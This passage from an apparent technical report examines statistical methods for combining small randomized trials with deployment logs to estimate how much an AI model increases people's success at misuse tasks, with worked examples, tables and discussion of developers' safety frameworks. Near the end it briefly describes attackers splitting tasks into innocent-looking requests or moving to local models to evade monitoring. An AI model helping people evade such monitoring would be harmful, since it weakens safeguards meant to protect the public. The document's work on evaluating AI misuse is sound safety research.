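The actual bias does not appear in this formula. If the evaluator wants to allow for a bias as large as the trial's standard error, the interval can be shorter than the trial's own by at most a constant factor, even if the logs are unbiased and however many the company supplies. The result applies to any confidence level above about 60%.

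Suppose either that uplift is 25 points and the logs are unbiased, or that uplift is 16.5 points and the logs overstate it by 8.5 points. The logs look the same in both cases, so only the trial can distinguish the cases, and the two uplift values differ by just one of the trial's standard errors. An interval that is reliable in both cases must therefore usually contain both 16.5 and 25.

The exception is when the evaluator knows in advance that the bias is far below sT. If the bias can't exceed 1 point, about the standard error of the pooled estimate, a slightly widened pooled interval is valid and far shorter than the trial's. The evaluator can't get this bound from D, because D's standard error is 8.6 points.

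However, the theorem treats intervals as equivalent when their lengths differ only by a constant factor, and a reduction of that size can still be useful. With a bias limit of 8.5 points, a valid interval extends about 10 points either way, compared with 16.6 for the trial alone, so it is 40% shorter.

Point estimation is easier, since anchored thresholding gives estimates almost as accurate as those of an analyst who knows the bias limit. An interval is harder because it must also show how accurate the estimate is, and an estimate can be accurate without anyone knowing that it is.

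So an evaluator can report a combined estimate alongside the trial's interval. The rule with k = 1 gives 15.9 points, and the interval of −4.6 to 28.6 remains valid because it was calculated without the logs. The logs can move this estimate only slightly, so it will always lie inside the interval. The estimate from soft-thresholding with a capped worst-case error, which is 18.0 here, will always lie inside it too. Reporting Cheng and Cai's intervals would be riskier, since in one simulation they contained the true value only 65% of the time.

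### The elastic interval

Yang and colleagues designed an interval for their pretest estimator that allows for the worst plausible bias. For a single effect, it works as follows:

1. Use D to find a range that contains the log bias with about 97.5% confidence.
2. For each bias in that range, simulate the errors of the pretest estimator and find the limits that contain 97.5% of them.
3. Take the lowest and highest of all these limits, and use them to form the interval.

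Both steps use 97.5% because 0.975 × 0.975 is about 0.95. If the test statistic is very large, the method treats the bias as obvious and uses an ordinary normal interval instead. In theory, the elastic interval contains the truth at least 95% of the time in large samples.

The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals in the 2020 simulations contained the true effect for a person with average characteristics. The simulations used 2,000 data sets at each strength of hidden confounding.

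| Strength of hidden confounding | Always pooled | Elastic interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94% | 95% |
| 0.29 | 81% | 93% |
| 0.51 | 20% | 92% |
| 0.89 | 0% | 96% |
| 2.69 | 0% | 95% |

The elastic interval's coverage ranged from 91.5% to 96.7% across all effects and settings. The shortfall at moderate confounding is too large to be simulation noise but small compared with the failure of pooling.

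The drawback of the elastic interval is its length. In the running example with a 5% pretest, the plausible log biases run from about −6 to 32 points, and the elastic interval runs from about −7 to 44. That is 51 points long, much longer than the trial's 33-point interval. An evaluator who used it would have added thousands of records and ended up less certain than with the trial alone.

Yang and colleagues label the chemotherapy interval, −11.5 to −3.7 points, a Wald interval, which assumes normally distributed errors and doesn't use this worst-case construction. Their theory rules out normally distributed errors when the bias is moderate, so the finding that chemotherapy helps is less certain than the interval suggests.

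### Intervals for a range of assumed biases

Lin and colleagues suggest reporting a series of intervals, each valid if the log bias is no larger than a stated limit. Readers can choose the limit they find credible. As the limit rises, the intervals widen until one includes zero. The limit at which this happens is the b-value, which Lin and colleagues express in trial standard errors.

For precision weighting the calculation is short. If the bias is at most B points, the pooled estimate is off by at most wB on average, where w is 0.986. When B is more than a couple of points, the interval extends

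0.986 × B + 1.645 × 1.0

points either way. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because a bias at the limit pushes nearly all the misses to one side. Chen and colleagues' version adds the whole of B to the usual margin, which is slightly wasteful. With B at 3 points it extends 4.9 points either way, compared with 4.6 here.

The finding that uplift is positive holds until the interval extends 24.8 points, which happens when B is about 23.5 points, a b-value of 2.8 trial standard errors. For soft-thresholding with the default cutoff of 1.96, it is about 2.9 standard errors, or 24.5 points, and the 5% pretest gives almost the same value.

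The three methods differ more in the lengths of their intervals. The table shows how many points each interval extends either way.

| Largest log bias allowed, points | Precision weighting | 5% pretest | Soft-thresholding | Trial alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 17 |
| 8.5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| No limit | Unlimited | 29 | 30 | 17 |

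Lin and colleagues recommend soft-thresholding because its intervals are nearly as short as precision weighting's when the limit on the bias is small, and they stop growing when the limit is large. The pretest's intervals are long even with a limit of 3 points, because they must cover the repetitions where the test rejects good logs and uses a bad trial estimate instead. Soft-thresholding is also easier to check, because its chance of a large error rises steadily with the bias, so an interval that is valid at the limit is valid for every smaller bias. For the pretest, the analyst has to search the whole range of biases up to the limit.

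These are good reasons to prefer it to the other two combined estimates. But if the evaluator must allow for a log bias of more than about 15 points, the trial alone gives a shorter interval than any of the three.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with the effect of schooling on earnings. For a subsample of black men, the estimate they treat as unbiased was too noisy to rule out zero effect. Combining it with a more precise but possibly biased estimate ruled out zero, provided the bias was small. Similarly, if a small uplift trial is too noisy to rule out zero uplift, combining it with deployment logs could do so, provided the log bias is small.

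A b-value of 23.5 or 24.5 points is less reassuring than it sounds, because it mostly restates the log estimate of 25 points. When the logs are very precise, the finding of positive uplift holds unless bias accounts for nearly all of that estimate. Bias can be that large, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled users, and the trial is too small to rule it out.

Zero may also be the wrong benchmark, since an evaluator may want to know whether uplift exceeds 10 points. For that threshold, the same calculation with precision weighting gives a b-value of about 13.4 points. This is nearly equal to the observed discrepancy of 13 points, so the conclusion that uplift exceeds 10 points is fragile.

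### Upper limits on uplift

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how large uplift could be. A one-sided 95% upper limit shows this more directly than a test against zero. For the trial alone, this limit is 12 + 1.645 × 8.5, or about 26 points.

For an upper limit, bias matters in only one direction. Logs that overstate uplift make the limit too high, which is cautious, while logs that understate it can make a dangerous model look safe. Let U be the most the evaluator thinks the logs could understate uplift. Lin and colleagues' one-sided formula, adapted to upper limits, gives for precision weighting

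upper limit = 24.8 + 1.6 + 0.99 × U

The limit is 26.5 points when U is 0, slightly higher than the trial's limit, and 31.4 points when U is 5. Adding the logs therefore weakens the reassurance in the running example, because the log estimate is well above the trial estimate.

Logs that showed little uplift could lower the upper limit. Suppose the log estimate were 5 points instead of 25. The pooled estimate would be 5.1, and the upper limit would be 6.7 + 0.99 × U. If the developer had decided that uplift below 20 points was acceptable, the upper limit would stay below that threshold unless the logs understated uplift by more than about 13.5 points. This b-value for safety is more useful to report than the b-value for a test against zero.

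Logs can understate uplift, for example because of task difficulty or bans. In this case D would be −7, and the trial would be compatible with an understatement of up to about 24 points. The trial therefore couldn't rule out the bias that would overturn the conclusion, so the developer would have to defend a smaller U on grounds other than the trial.

*Using a Two-Parameter Sensitivity Analysis Framework* (2024) gives another way to calculate an upper limit. The analyst sets one limit on hidden confounding in the observational data and another on how far the trial's participants may differ from the target population. For each possible effect, the analyst calculates a p-value from each source under the worst bias allowed, then combines the two using Fisher's method, which multiplies them, to see whether the sources together rule out that effect. The upper limit is the largest effect not ruled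 out.

In the running example, a simplified version with the original log estimate of 25 points and U at 5 gives an upper limit of about 30 points. This limit never exceeds about 32, however large U becomes, whereas the limit from precision weighting keeps rising. Both 30 and 32 are still higher than the trial's 26.

The full method assumes that the treatment changes every trial participant's outcome by the same amount. This can't hold for an outcome recorded as success or failure, where the effect on each person must be −1, 0 or 1. An evaluator would need either a version of the method that works for average effects or a graded outcome for which a constant effect is at least possible.

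The evaluator should choose which limit to report before seeing the results, because reporting the lowest of several 95% limits would give less than 95% confidence. To use both sources, she can calculate a 97.5% limit from each and report the smaller, which keeps the overall confidence at 95% or more. The trial's limit would then be 28.7 points. With a log estimate of 5 points, the logs' limit would be about 7 points plus U, so the logs would lower the reported limit only if U were less than about 22 points.

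## How well has combining worked on language-model logs?

Most of the evidence for these weighting rules comes from theory, simulations and medicine. Jin and Syrgkanis ran the closest published test on language models. Adding logs to a small experiment often helped, but the gains were small and no method was consistently best. The logs and experiments were artificial, and the test compared models with one another rather than with having no model.

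### Three sources of data

Jin and Syrgkanis ask how well each of several models would perform if everyone used it. They assume that a developer has three sources:

- A large log, in which users chose their own model. Each entry has a prompt, a model, its output and a score for that output.
- A small experiment, which records the same things but assigns the model at random.
- A simulator, which reruns any model on a stored prompt to show what it would have written.

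Suppose critical readers choose model A and an equal number of lenient readers choose model B. Critical readers give a concise summary 70 points out of 100 and a long one 50, while lenient readers give 90 and 70. A writes concisely 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In the logs, A averages 64 and B averages 76, but if everyone used both models, A would average 74 and B 66.

The experiment and the simulator recover the right values in three steps:

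1. In the experiment, chance decides who gets which model, so both types of reader score both kinds of summary in equal numbers. Concise summaries average 80 and long ones 60.
2. The simulator shows how often each model writes each kind of summary.
3. Weighting the scores by these frequencies gives 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74 for A and 66 for B.

In general, the value of model a for prompt x is

q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over the outputs M that model a writes for x,

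where r(x, m) is the average score that output m gets for prompt x in the experiment. The logs appear nowhere in this formula. They can make the estimate of r less noisy, though a method that uses them this way may let some of their bias back in.

The experiment alone would be enough for the models it includes, because random assignment already makes each model's average score unbiased. The simulator still helps by letting each score inform the estimate for every model. For example, a reader's score for a concise summary from B also helps to estimate the value of A.

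The theorem requires several conditions besides randomization. The simulator must reproduce what the model would write in deployment, and the experiment must include outputs of that kind. A given user must score a given output the same way in every source. The user's traits may affect the output only through the prompt, and the choice of model may affect the score only through the output. The prompts in the experiment must represent the population of interest.

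### Six ways to use the logs

The six methods differ in how they estimate the scoring rule, r.

| Method | Role of the logs | Role of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | Fits the rule |
| Logs only | Fit the rule | None |
| Learned features | Extra labels, such as user ratings, show which features of an output to use | Fits the rule to those features |
| Correction | Provide a first version of the rule | Estimates its error, which is then subtracted |
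| Pooling | Fit the rule jointly with the experiment | Also sets the weight on the logs, by cross-validation |
| Pooled correction | Provide a first version and help estimate its error | Also sets the weight on the logs |

Pooling is the cross-validated method described earlier. Jin and Syrgkanis did not test the pretest, the k = 1 rule or soft-thresholding, so their results are only indirect evidence about those rules.

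Even the logs-only method is better than comparing the models' raw logged scores, because it learns a scoring rule and applies it to every model's outputs. In the example, concise summaries in the logs average 76 and long ones 64, so the method estimates about 72 for A and 68 for B. This ranks the two models correctly but understates the gap between them.

### A test with known answers

In the first test, a formula generated the scores, so the researchers knew each model's true value. They used six levels of confounding and ran each setting 30 times. They measured regret, which is how many points are lost on average when each prompt goes to the model a method recommends instead of the best one. All figures below are on a 100-point scale.

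| Log entries | Experimental results | Method with the lowest regret, by number of confounding levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | Pooling 2, correction 2, logs only 1, pooled correction 1 |
| 20,000 | 20 | Pooling 6 |
| 2,000 | 100 | Pooling 3, logs only 3 |
| 20,000 | 100 | Experiment only 5, pooling 1 |

The winner's lead over the next method was never more than 0.21 points. In the last two rows, the log-based methods did worse with ten times as many logs, because the experiment-only method ignores the logs and so has the same regret in both rows. At the highest level of confounding, the regret of the logs-only method rose by at least 0.2 points. Extra logs shouldn't normally make an estimate worse, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

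Uplift is an average, so errors in the models' estimated average values are more relevant to it than regret. Across the 24 settings, the typical error was 2.1 points for pooling, 2.7 for logs only and 3.0 for experiment only. Pooling cut the experiment's error by about 30%, roughly what doubling the experiment's size would usually achieve. This is the study's best evidence that combining the two sources can give more accurate estimates than either alone.

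### News summaries

The second test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarizing systems, most of them built on Google's Gemma 3 models. Jin and Syrgkanis stored one summary for each article and system, and an AI judge scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four imaginary types of user gave these qualities different weights. The researchers drew both the logs and the experiments from the stored summaries. In the logs, each type of user favoured certain systems.

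The table shows the average regret under the simpler of two scoring formulas.

| Method | 2,000 logs, 20 results | 2,000 logs, 200 results | 20,000 logs, 20 results | 20,000 logs, 200 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Logs only | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Correction | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Experiment only | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| Learned features | 3.30 | 1.84 | 3.65 | 1.24 |

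With 20 experimental results, about one per system, using the logs reduced regret by 0.42 or 0.20 points. With 200 results, using the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the logs.

The experiment-only method never uses the logs, yet its regret with 20 results was 1.70 in one column and 1.40 in the other. That difference is about as large as the benefit of using the logs, which again suggests that these figures are noisy.

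Pooling hardly combined the experiment with the logs here, apparently because cross-validation put nearly all the weight on the logs. Pooling's regret stayed the same when the experiment grew tenfold, and its errors in estimating the systems' average values were almost identical to those of the logs-only method.

A separate set of runs on the same summaries showed the opposite pattern. With 20,000 log entries and 20 experimental results, using the experiment alone did better at four of the six levels of confounding, but with 100 results, pooling did better at five. The study therefore doesn't establish an experiment size above which logs stop helping.

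The learned-features method estimated the systems' average values best, even though its recommendations were poor. With 20,000 log entries and 100 experimental results, its typical error was 2.3 points, compared with 4.8 for logs only and 10.9 for experiment only. It may have done well simply because its predictions stayed close to the overall average, which works well if the systems' averages are similar. Its features also came partly from the judge's own data on each summary, which ordinary usage logs would not contain.

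### When the logs helped

Jin and Syrgkanis say the best-performing method depends on how many unbiased results the experiment provides and how closely the information in the logs matches the outcome of interest. The evidence for the second factor is stronger.

The other scoring formula for the summaries was close to pass or fail, giving high scores only to those nearly perfect on the qualities a user cared about most. Averaged over the same four combinations of sizes, regret was 3.8 points for experiment only, 4.2 for pooling and 4.8 for logs only. This result matters to evaluators because success at a misuse task is usually pass or fail too.

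The third test used patches that AI coding agents wrote for real software bugs. Jin and Syrgkanis used 2,000 log entries and 100 experimental results throughout and varied the scoring formula. When the formula ignored whether a patch fixed the bug and rewarded only qualities such as small size and focus, the learned-features method did 0.4 points better than the stronger of two alternatives, pooling and using the logs alone. When fixing the bug had its maximum weight, the method did 4.2 points worse than the stronger alternative. Its features, which described the patches' appearance, explained 35% of the variation in scores in the first case and 8% in the second.

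Most of the other differences were tiny, with the best two methods within 0.15 points of each other in 20 of the 25 settings. Misuse logs could have the same weakness as the patch features, since it is easier to tell from a transcript how polished an answer is than whether it would work.

### From comparing models to measuring uplift

Rerunning a model in the simulator doesn't show what a person would produce without one. That output depends directly on the person's skill, which breaks the assumption that a user's traits matter only through the prompt. An evaluator would still need randomized results, or outside data on non-users, to estimate how people perform without a model.

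The same assumption limits the theorem to a single exchange, as Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge. In a long conversation, a skilled user may notice an error and ask a better follow-up question, so skill affects the later answers.

Li (2026) shows in *When Both Sides Adapt* that this can even reverse a comparison. In Li's example, an old and a new model both write usable emails for 90% of routine requests, but the old one succeeds with 30% of difficult requests and the new one with 70%. The new model's better drafts encourage people to try something difficult next, so its success rate in the second round is 72%, compared with 83% for the old model. Replaying the old model's second-round prompts on the new model would instead put the new model about 4 points ahead.

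Fixing the misuse task stops people from moving on to a harder one, but they can still change their questions, check the answers or give up. A developer could use another AI model to simulate the user, but *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that a simulated user's unstated traits can shift with the intervention being tested, which reintroduces confounding.

To estimate uplift, r would also have to be the chance that a person succeeds after receiving a particular answer, rather than a score for the answer itself. A trial could estimate that chance in principle, but 100 people would provide very few examples for learning how thousands of different answers affect success.

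The artificial data also made the problem easier. The logs and experiments used the same articles, types of user and scoring method, so the only bias in the logs came from the choice of model. Real usage logs and uplift trials differ in all these respects. The logs were also less varied than their size suggests. Each run set aside a fifth of the articles for testing, so a log of 20,000 entries contained fewer than 800 distinct summaries. Jin and Syrgkanis say that live randomized trials should still confirm any deployment decision.

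### Studies with real users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) paired randomized and logged data from real users, though to study emotional use rather than misuse uplift. It analysed over 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT. It doesn't combine the trial and observational results into a single weighted estimate.

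Logs can also improve a trial by showing who used the model. For *Generative AI in Action* (2026), researchers gave some of Alibaba's customer-service workers access to an AI assistant and recorded how often they followed its suggestions. This let them estimate the effect of use separately from the effect of access. In an uplift trial, if access raised success by 12 percentage points and 80% of those given access used the model, the effect on those users would be 15 points, provided that access had no effect on the rest.

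Developers could also record more of the randomness in ordinary use. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proposes storing an answer that the model could have given but didn't, along with its probability relative to the answer the user saw. Such records would help compare answers but wouldn't measure the effect of access to the model.

The strongest test on real logs is a Meta study of user engagement. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logs to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They ran candidate versions of an assistant on 4,832 stored conversations and scored the responses. Using past randomized experiments, they then calibrated the differences in score to predict effects on engagement. They fixed this calibration before testing it on 113 comparisons from eight later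 experiments.

| | Log-trained score alone | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear effects predicted | 72 | 75 |
| Confirmed by the experiment | 24 | 58 |
| Significant effect in the opposite direction | 31 | 0 |

The remaining predictions were for effects that the experiments could not distinguish from zero. Almost all of the improvement came from 35 comparisons between models of different capability tiers, where the uncalibrated score got the direction wrong 31 times. The improvement for the 78 comparisons within a tier was small and could have been zero.

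Log-based scores can therefore consistently point in the wrong direction, and randomized experiments can reveal and correct the error. But Meta chose its calibration using 552 comparisons from 19 earlier experiments, while an uplift evaluator may have only one small trial.

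## How would an evaluator apply this to a misuse task?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied these estimators to misuse uplift, so the procedure below is a proposal. The closest study is the test by Jin and Syrgkanis, which compared language models with one another. In the running example, the choice of weighting rule determines whether the estimated uplift is above or below a limit of 20 points.

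### Planning the comparison

The evaluator first chooses a harmless task that requires similar skills to the harmful one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. The model worked alone, but people could attempt a similar task with and without the model's help.

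She then writes down the estimand. It might be the difference in success within two weeks between people who have taken one or two relevant college courses and have the model with its safeguards on, and similar people who have only a search engine. Gupta and colleagues recruited from roughly this range of education. They excluded experts partly because they thought experts' existing skill would inflate measured uplift. That skill shouldn't inflate uplift in a randomized trial, because both groups would include experts, but it could in logs.

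One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that evaluators could record in advance what each possible result would imply about the real world. The practitioner also warned that a trial covers only some routes to harm, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator also fixes the weighting rule, its cutoff, the method for adjusting the logs and the level of uplift that would trigger action. An outside party should hold a dated copy of this plan, because a company that can choose the rule after seeing the results can often pick one that produces the answer it wants.

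The trial and the logs need to include the same characteristics for each person and the same measure of success. Ordinary logs rarely contain either, so the company could invite some users, and some people who don't use the model, to complete the same questionnaire and short unaided test as the trial participants. Graders could then score everyone's finished work without knowing who had the model.

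The evaluator should also check which safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An analyst who assumed the filters covered every conversation would have misdescribed the access those contractors had.

### Building the log comparison

Each person's record should start at an event she didn't choose, such as the day the company gave her account access. Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, explains that people often consult an AI assistant in the middle of a burst of activity, so an analysis that starts at that moment credits the assistant with activity that was already under way. Of 48 hand-picked industry sources on web activity, 37 defined exposure by a user's own action. Someone attempting a misuse task might similarly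 turn to a model when she is already close to finishing.

Phased releases offer a better comparison. If server capacity or geography determines who gets a model first, early and late users may differ little in skill or motivation. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers such releases an underused source of evidence that takes fairly little extra work, since companies often release products in phases anyway. The comparison measures uplift over whatever the late users had in the meantime, which may be an older model.

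The evaluator then calculates L, subtracts T to get D, and applies the rule she chose. She should publish T, L, D and the combined estimate, since the combined estimate alone would hide a large difference between T and L.

### Applying a threshold of 20 points

Suppose the company has promised to add safeguards if uplift reaches 20 points (an invented threshold). The trial estimate is 12 points and the log estimate is 25, a discrepancy of 13. The next table gives the precision-weighted interval for several assumed limits on log bias, with the trial's interval in the last row.

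| Largest log bias allowed, points | 95% interval for uplift | Position relative to 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9 to 26.8 | Above |
| 3 | 20.2 to 29.4 | Above |
| 8.5 | 14.8 to 34.8 | Includes 20 |
| 13 | 10.4 to 39.3 | Includes 20 |
| No limit (trial alone) | −4.6 to 28.6 | Includes 20 |

An evaluator can conclude that uplift is above 20 points only if the bias in the deployment logs is at most about 3.2 points (the b-value for this threshold). The observed discrepancy is four times as large.

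The estimates from earlier sections fall on different sides of the threshold depending on the weighting rule. The last column shows how many of the 50 people with the model would have to succeed for the estimate to reach 20 points, if the control group's result and the logs stayed the same. In the actual trial, 15 succeeded.

| Rule | Estimate, points | Reaches 20? | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
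| Trial alone | 12 | No | 19 |
| Gradual weight, k = 1 | 15.9 | No | 17 |
| Soft-thresholding, capped | 18.0 | No | 16 |
| 5% pretest | 24.8 | Yes | 14 |
| Precision weighting | 24.8 | Yes | Any number |
| Logs alone | 25 | Yes | Any number |

If between 14 and 18 people in the model group succeed, the pretest triggers safeguards but the trial alone doesn't. If that group's true success rate is 30%, more than half of all trials would produce a count in this range, so the choice of rule would often matter more than the trial's result.

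### When missing real uplift is worse than a false alarm

The weighting rules are designed to keep squared error small, and squared error is the same whether an estimate is 8 points too low or 8 points too high. Squared error is the wrong criterion if underestimating uplift could lead a company to release a dangerous model without enough protection.

Suppose each point of underestimation is nine times as harmful as a point of overestimation. The best figure to act on is then the one that the true uplift has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If the evaluator uses the trial alone and treats all values of uplift as equally plausible beforehand, this figure is 12 + 1.28 × 8.5, or about 22.9 points. In general, if underestimation is r times as harmful, the evaluator should use the figure that uplift has a 1/(1 + r) chance of exceeding. That figure is 12 points when the two errors are equally harmful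 and reaches 20 when r is about 5. The one-sided 95% upper limit, 26 points, corresponds to an r of 19.

False alarms can also do harm by delaying a model's release or prompting unnecessary safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. Safeguards can also take a lot of computing power to run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of new monitoring for the company's Astra model at about 20%.

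If omitting needed safeguards would do more harm than adding unneeded ones, an evaluator can compare the trial's upper limit for uplift with the threshold. In the running example the limit is 26 points, so the company adds safeguards. If a model's true uplift were 20 points, the company would fail to add them only about 5% of the time.

The objection is that small trials produce high upper limits even for fairly safe models. With 50 people per arm, a model whose true uplift is 10 points would trigger safeguards about two-thirds of the time. With 200 per arm, that falls to about 23%. This gives a developer a reason to run a larger trial, whereas under the pretest a developer benefits from running a tiny one. But if the true uplift is 12 points, the developer needs about 345 people per arm for an 80% chance of an upper limit below 20. The largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, had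 153 people in total.

That trial would still have passed, because the success rate was so low that even doubling it would have added only about 7 percentage points. The evaluator therefore has to choose a percentage-point threshold that suits the task's baseline success rate, and may also need a limit on the ratio of success rates when success is rare.

An evaluator could also use the logs only to raise the trial estimate, never to lower it. This prevents misleadingly low log estimates from making a model look safe, but log estimates that are too high can still inflate the result.

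The one-way rule also overestimates uplift when the logs are unbiased, because it uses them only when chance has made the trial estimate too low. In the running example, the average overestimate would be about 1.6 points with k = 1 and 3.4 with precision weighting. A developer would have no reason to share its logs, since they could only make its model look worse. The upper limit is the better choice for a safety decision because its error rate is known and doesn't depend on the logs.

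### How uplift evidence enters real decisions

Published frameworks differ in how they treat inconclusive evidence. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The running trial's 12-point uplift would be large enough but not significant (p is about 0.16), so the model would pass. If the true uplift were 20 points, more than a third of trials this size would still fail to reach significance. The framework also corrects for testing many measures, which makes missing a real uplift more likely.

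By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company adds safety margins and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Applied to the running trial, this approach would trigger safeguards.

Developers have made such decisions. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds develop weapons. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, says further tests had convinced the company that the model met the threshold. The cyber decision concerned what the model could do with the right tools and without a person guiding each step, so a human uplift trial would have provided only part of the relevant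 evidence.

Neither company gives a threshold in percentage points. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The policy recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version instead tied capability levels to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not implement them in time. An uplift estimate can support a strong argument, but someone still has to decide how many percentage points count as significant.

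OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats is based on whether a model meaningfully helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A trial could approximate that baseline by blocking AI tools in the control group. This would be hard to do with logs, because many people who don't use the company's model now have AI in their search engine. A log comparison could therefore understate uplift over the 2021 baseline even without confounding.

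The framework by Gupta and colleagues also has a reliability criterion, which is easy to mistake for uplift but doesn't measure what the model added, because it ignores plans made without the model. Experts estimated how likely each model-assisted plan was to succeed in delivering a weapon, and the researchers compared the average with the share of historical plots that had got that far. Chemical plans averaged 11% against a bar of 55%, and radiological plans averaged 23% against a bar of 7%. Only the radiological plans passed, though they would have failed the chemical bar.

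OpenAI describes its final determinations as holistic and lists monitoring after release among its sources of evidence, so logs can already influence decisions without anyone stating how much weight they get. A formal rule would make that weight visible, which is a good reason to calculate a combined estimate even if the estimate doesn't settle the decision. The evaluator should state which version of a framework she used, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

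### What the logs can't supply

Malicious users are rare. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, the 4,000 users in the running example probably include none, so their average uplift is almost no evidence of how much attackers gain. Even if an automatic detector caught 90% of malicious users and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be malicious. Uplift among flagged users would therefore still mostly reflect harmless people.

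The logs may also attribute an attacker's work to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a case where attackers stole a company's API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Logs organized by account could attribute this activity to the company. Anthropic also says that publicly available attack software now automates much of the process, so an attacker's success may depend on tools that the model provider never sees.

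People who know a company is watching may split a task into innocent-looking requests or move to a model that runs on their own computer. Recorded success would then fall even if the model was as useful as before, and an evaluator who compared success before and after would wrongly credit the company's safeguards with the drop. Anthropic reports that persistent attackers continually test its defences, so the most capable users may adapt fastest.

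Logs also provide little evidence of what people can do after they stop using the model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that a student who delegated an assignment and one who learned through dialogue can hand in indistinguishable work. This matters for misuse because someone who has learned a skill keeps it after a ban. A trial could test whether participants learned the skill by having them attempt a second harmless task without the model.

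### Using the logs to sharpen the trial

Logs can improve a trial without contributing an estimate of uplift. An analyst can train a model on them to predict success from characteristics such as experience and performance on the unaided test. She then calculates a prediction for each trial participant, using only information from before randomization, and adjusts the trial estimate:

adjusted T = T − β × (average prediction with the model − average prediction without it)

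Regression on the trial data gives β, which measures how well the predictions track actual success. Suppose the model group happened to get slightly stronger people, so that predicted success averages 22% there and 18% in the control group. If β is 1, the 4-point gap is subtracted from the unadjusted uplift of 12 points, leaving 8. If the predictions are useless, β is close to zero and the estimate hardly changes.

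Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) call this property "do no harm" in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between prediction and outcome, assumed here to be the same in both arms. Confounding in the logs may make the predictions worse, but it doesn't bias the estimated effect because randomization still determines who gets the model. The guarantee applies to large samples, so estimating β could reduce precision slightly in a trial of 100 people. Some other methods use the predictions at full strength instead of estimating β, which can increase the variance when the predictions are poor.

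Gains are usually modest. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of 50 biomedical trials in which adjusting for participants' characteristics reduced the variance by a median of 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. In the running example, that would be like having 53 people per arm instead of 50. A review of eight large social science experiments found a median reduction of about 25%, which would be like having 67 people per arm. The k = 1 rule can do better, and would be like having about 105 people per arm, but only if the logs are unbiased.

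*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) uses language models to predict outcomes from participants' characteristics, including free text, which is hard to put in a table. An evaluator could ask volunteers beforehand how they would approach the task, then use a language model to score their answers. Arbour and colleagues advise keeping such predictions as probabilities, since converting them to yes or no discards information.

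### Choosing whom to test next

The logs can also guide recruitment. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Observationally Informed Adaptive Causal Experimental Design*, start from this equation:

uplift for a type of person = log estimate for that type + correction

The experiment estimates only the correction. After each result, the method selects the person and treatment expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. If the goal is a decision, it focuses on people whose effect could be above or below the threshold.

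Suppose the uplift estimated from the logs is 5 points for beginners, 22 for people with some experience and 45 for experts. If the threshold is 20 points, even a small correction could change the decision for the middle group, so the evaluator might recruit more people from that group. She should still recruit some beginners and experts, because the bias in the log estimates may be large.

Gao and colleagues prove that this approach learns faster than starting from nothing if the correction varies more smoothly between people than the outcomes do. They also rely on the transport and overlap conditions, and overlap fails for real attackers because no experiment can recruit them. Their tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data, so the advantage in a real uplift trial is unknown.

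Their algorithm chooses both whom to recruit and which treatment each person gets. An evaluator who wants the protection of randomization should use the logs only to choose participants and tasks, and assign AI access at random. If she recruits one group more heavily, she also has to reweight the results to estimate average uplift in the target population.

Biased logs can still guide recruitment if they rank groups correctly, as the opt-in data in Young and Dillon's test did for the targeted outcome. *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025) describes conditions under which confounding shifts estimates but preserves their ranking.

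### Randomizing access inside the product

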